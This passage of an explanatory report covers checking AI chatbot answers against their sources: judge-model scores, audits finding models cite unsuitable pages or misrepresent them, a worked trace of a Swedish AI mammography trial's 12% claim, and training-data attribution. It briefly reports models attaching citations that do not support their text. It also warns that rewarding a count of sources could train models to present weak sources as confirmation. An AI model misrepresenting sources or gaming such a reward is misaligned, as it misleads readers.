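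A model with 4 billion parameters gave the right overall grade for 38% of the examples before training on similar examples and 84% after. The best model tested, GLM-5.3-Flash, has about 80 times as many parameters and scored 87%. These scores are probably higher than they would be on ordinary answers, because human experts had removed 332 examples where they disagreed with the AI judges.

The results for the individual checks are more useful for tracing. The trained model had an F1 score of 0.89 for judging whether sources had separate origins. Its lowest score was 0.71, for judging whether an answer had overstated or understated sources that agreed. Recognising reprints therefore seems easier than recognising overstatement, such as when "may help some patients" becomes "helps patients".

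Zhao and colleagues also used this small model to train another to write better-supported answers from fixed search results, so the second model couldn't add studies that the search had missed. The share of 512 answers that passed every check rose from 5% to 10%. But the share that failed because their sources all traced back to a single origin also rose, from 24% to 34%, largely because many answers that had previously lacked a valid citation now had several.

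The grading works poorly for news about new research, which often rests on one study. An answer that accurately describes that study and its lack of replication still fails the third check. The number of roots is useful to readers, but if developers reward models for reaching two, they could train them to present weak sources as confirmation.

### Real pages that are the wrong kind of source

A citation can lead to a real page and still be a poor basis for an answer. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) put 11,200 questions from 28 online communities to ten models that search the web, then checked 761,495 citations by comparing each sentence with the page it cited. GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, classified the citations, and its labels agreed well with human labels on a sample.

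Seo and colleagues judged 27.1% of the citations to come from an unsuitable type of source for the subject, such as a personal blog cited on a medical question. Company sites supplied about 21% of all citations, compared with 9% for research. In 30.6% of cases, the citing sentence seriously misrepresented the cited page or had no support in it. Xu and colleagues found a much lower share of unsupported claims in Google's AI Overviews, 11%, but they counted claims, whereas Seo and colleagues judged each citation against its own page.

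The two failures rarely had the same cause. GPT-5 cited unsuitable sources 8.0% of the time and misrepresented its sources in 42.3% of citations. A Claude Haiku model cited unsuitable sources 30.1% of the time and misrepresented its sources in 12.3% of citations. An audit would need to check both the type of source and whether the page supports the text to catch both the blogs and the invented support.

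Seo and colleagues rated each source's suitability by its category, so an expert's blog would score no better than anyone else's. They could retrieve only 58% of the cited web addresses. The missing pages were disproportionately from forums, so the researchers expect the true failure rates to be higher.

*NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) classifies the sources in answers about political news as primary, scholarly, think tank, journalistic, commercial or informal. Experts applied these labels fairly consistently (an agreement score of 0.83, where 1 is perfect), and an AI judge matched them with a macro-F1 score of 0.75. A university's press release doesn't clearly fit one category, since it is both a first-hand account and promotion. The benchmark's accuracy test is also lenient towards exaggeration, because raters mark a claim false only if evidence clearly contradicts it.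 A claim that one thing causes another would probably pass even if the study had found only a correlation.

### A worked example: AI and breast screening

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), published in the *Lancet* in January, reports the final results of a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening. The researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their scans read with AI support or by two radiologists without it. The AI marked suspicious areas and sorted scans by risk, so that some needed only one radiologist.

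The claim to trace is the headline of AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* (2026). Interval cancers are those that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one.

The sources are easy to find in this case. AJMC, a US health-care news outlet, listed the paper and the *Lancet*'s press release in its references. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* repeats that release almost word for word under the same headline. Lund University, where the researchers work, issued its own release, *AI support in breast cancer screening*, which linked to the paper.

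All these texts share one evidence root, the trial. The website AuntMinnie also included a comment from Kristina Lång, who led the trial. An interview might count as separate first-hand reporting on her views, but it adds no evidence about how many cancers AI prevents or misses. The number of roots therefore depends on the claim as well as the documents.

The comparison with the paper shows that the evidence differs between outcomes. The p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if AI had no effect. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

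| Outcome | With AI | Without AI | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% | 0.031 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 | 0.41 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 | about 0.27 |
| Larger interval cancers | 38 | 48 | about 0.28 |
| Interval cancers of more aggressive types | 43 | 59 | about 0.11 |

Gommers and colleagues reported the first two p-values. They described the last three differences without giving a test in the abstract, so those p-values are rough estimates. The two groups were almost the same size, so the difference between two counts, a and b, can be divided by its approximate standard deviation:

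z = (b − a)/√(a + b)

For all interval cancers, z is 11/√175, or 0.83, which matches the published p-value of 0.41. The threshold for significance is about 1.96, and the other three z values are all below 1.6.

The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so the 12% reduction could easily be due to chance. The trial still met its aim, which was to show that AI support was not much worse than the usual method. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, and the interval's upper limit of 18% was just inside that margin. HealthDay kept this meaning in its headline, *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026).

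The opening of the *Lancet* release, as ecancer reproduced it, was less precise. It stated that AI support "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12% in the years following". This presents the reduction as established and omits the word "interval". A reader might conclude that fewer women in the AI group were diagnosed with cancer, when in fact more were. The detection rates and interval cancers imply totals of about 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other.

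Most of the improvement in the detection rate came from finding more cancers at screening. By the same calculation, screening found roughly 340 cancers with AI and 260 without, while the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. If both groups had had 93 interval cancers, the detection rate with AI would still have been about 78%. Some of the additional cancers found at screening might never have caused symptoms, a known problem with screening that the detection rate doesn't measure.

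Lund University's release gave the counts of interval cancers, 82 and 93, so a careful reader could see how small the difference was. But it did not mention that the difference was not statistically significant. It also reported 19% fewer large cancers, although the paper's figures of 38 and 48 give 21%. The most obvious mistake was in the headline of Allegretto's news article, *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, which contradicts the article's own report that interval cancers fell by 12%.

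Software that looks only for correlations presented as causes would probably not have flagged the 12% claim, because the study was a randomised trial, which can justify the word "reduces" when the evidence establishes an effect. The problem was the uncertainty of the result, which a checker can judge only by reading the confidence interval.

A checker would also have to read beyond the paper's conclusion. The abstract presents the differences in invasive, larger and more aggressive cancers as descriptive, but then lists "fewer interval cancers with unfavourable characteristics" among the trial's favourable outcomes. The release's headline is close to that sentence, so someone who compared only the two conclusions would find little exaggeration, even though the counts behind them are weak evidence.

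The trial also led to several papers. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women. Detection was 6.1 per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that just missed significance (p = 0.052). Because the final results include those women, the two analyses do not independently confirm each other.

A chatbot has more room than a headline, so it can now restate the claim this way: "In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, screening with AI support detected 80.5% of breast cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but this difference could be due to chance."

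### Tracing an answer to its training text

Checking whether a study supports a model's answer is different from finding out where the model learned it. A model could learn a correct claim from a careless press release, or an exaggerated one from the paper. A researcher can check the claim against the study without seeing the model's training data, but explaining why the model makes the claim requires access to that data and usually to the model's parameters.

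OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, searches the training data of the institute's open OLMo models for passages that exactly match parts of an answer. It might show that a sentence about data centres appears in a press release and 20 news stories. This would be good evidence that the model could have learned the wording there, but not that it did. Common phrases match many irrelevant pages, and the search misses sources that the model has paraphrased. Outsiders can't run the same search on chatbots whose training data is secret.

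Influence functions address the causal question more directly. They estimate how the probability of an answer would change if a document had counted slightly more in training. A simple version is

influence ≈ gₐᵀH⁻¹g_d

Here gₐ lists how much the prediction penalty on the answer would change with a small change in each parameter, and g_d lists the same for the document. H describes how those rates of change vary as the parameters change. A positive result means that giving the document more weight would have made the answer more likely.

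For a model with 7 billion parameters, the matrix H would have 49 quintillion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. The result estimates the effect of a small change in a document's weight in training, and it can be wrong about what would happen if developers removed the document entirely. If ten stories are nearly identical, each may also seem to matter little, because the other nine would have taught the model the same thing. Grouping copies before adding up their influence would give a better idea of the press release's total effect.

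A link in a chatbot's answer doesn't prove that the answer came from the linked page, because the model can write a sentence from memory and attach a page it has just retrieved. This may be one reason so many cited pages don't support the text.

### Where a trace ends without an answer

Many claims about technology have no paper behind them. If a battery maker announces that its new product is safer, the evidence is the company's own test, and the announcement may be the only public account of it. A checker can still find out whether a newspaper repeated the announcement accurately, as with the reports of Anthropic's blackmail experiment, but can't tell whether the test was sound unless the company publishes its methods and data. Without those, a model should state at most that the company reports the result and has not released enough detail for others to check it.

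Paywalls cause a similar problem even when a paper exists. The university's record of the Swedish trial includes the abstract, but the publisher reserves all rights to the article, including for AI training and text mining. A developer that respects this could have the press releases and news coverage but not the full paper. The abstract was enough to correct the 12% claim because it contained the confidence interval, but for many studies the abstract won't be enough. Thelwall found that abstracts in many fields make stronger claims than discussions, which suggests that a checker who relies on abstracts will miss some exaggeration.

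Tracing a claim to its study also doesn't catch the study's own faults, including the unjustified causal claims that many papers make. A stricter checker would compare the claim with the study's design and data instead of its conclusions. That is closer to peer review than to matching sentences, and the checker might reject a causal claim that the researchers had good reasons to make.

Finally, comparing one claim with one study does not reveal framing, such as that in the story about six overheated batteries. A checker would have to identify which of the study's main results the story omits, then see whether other studies found something different.
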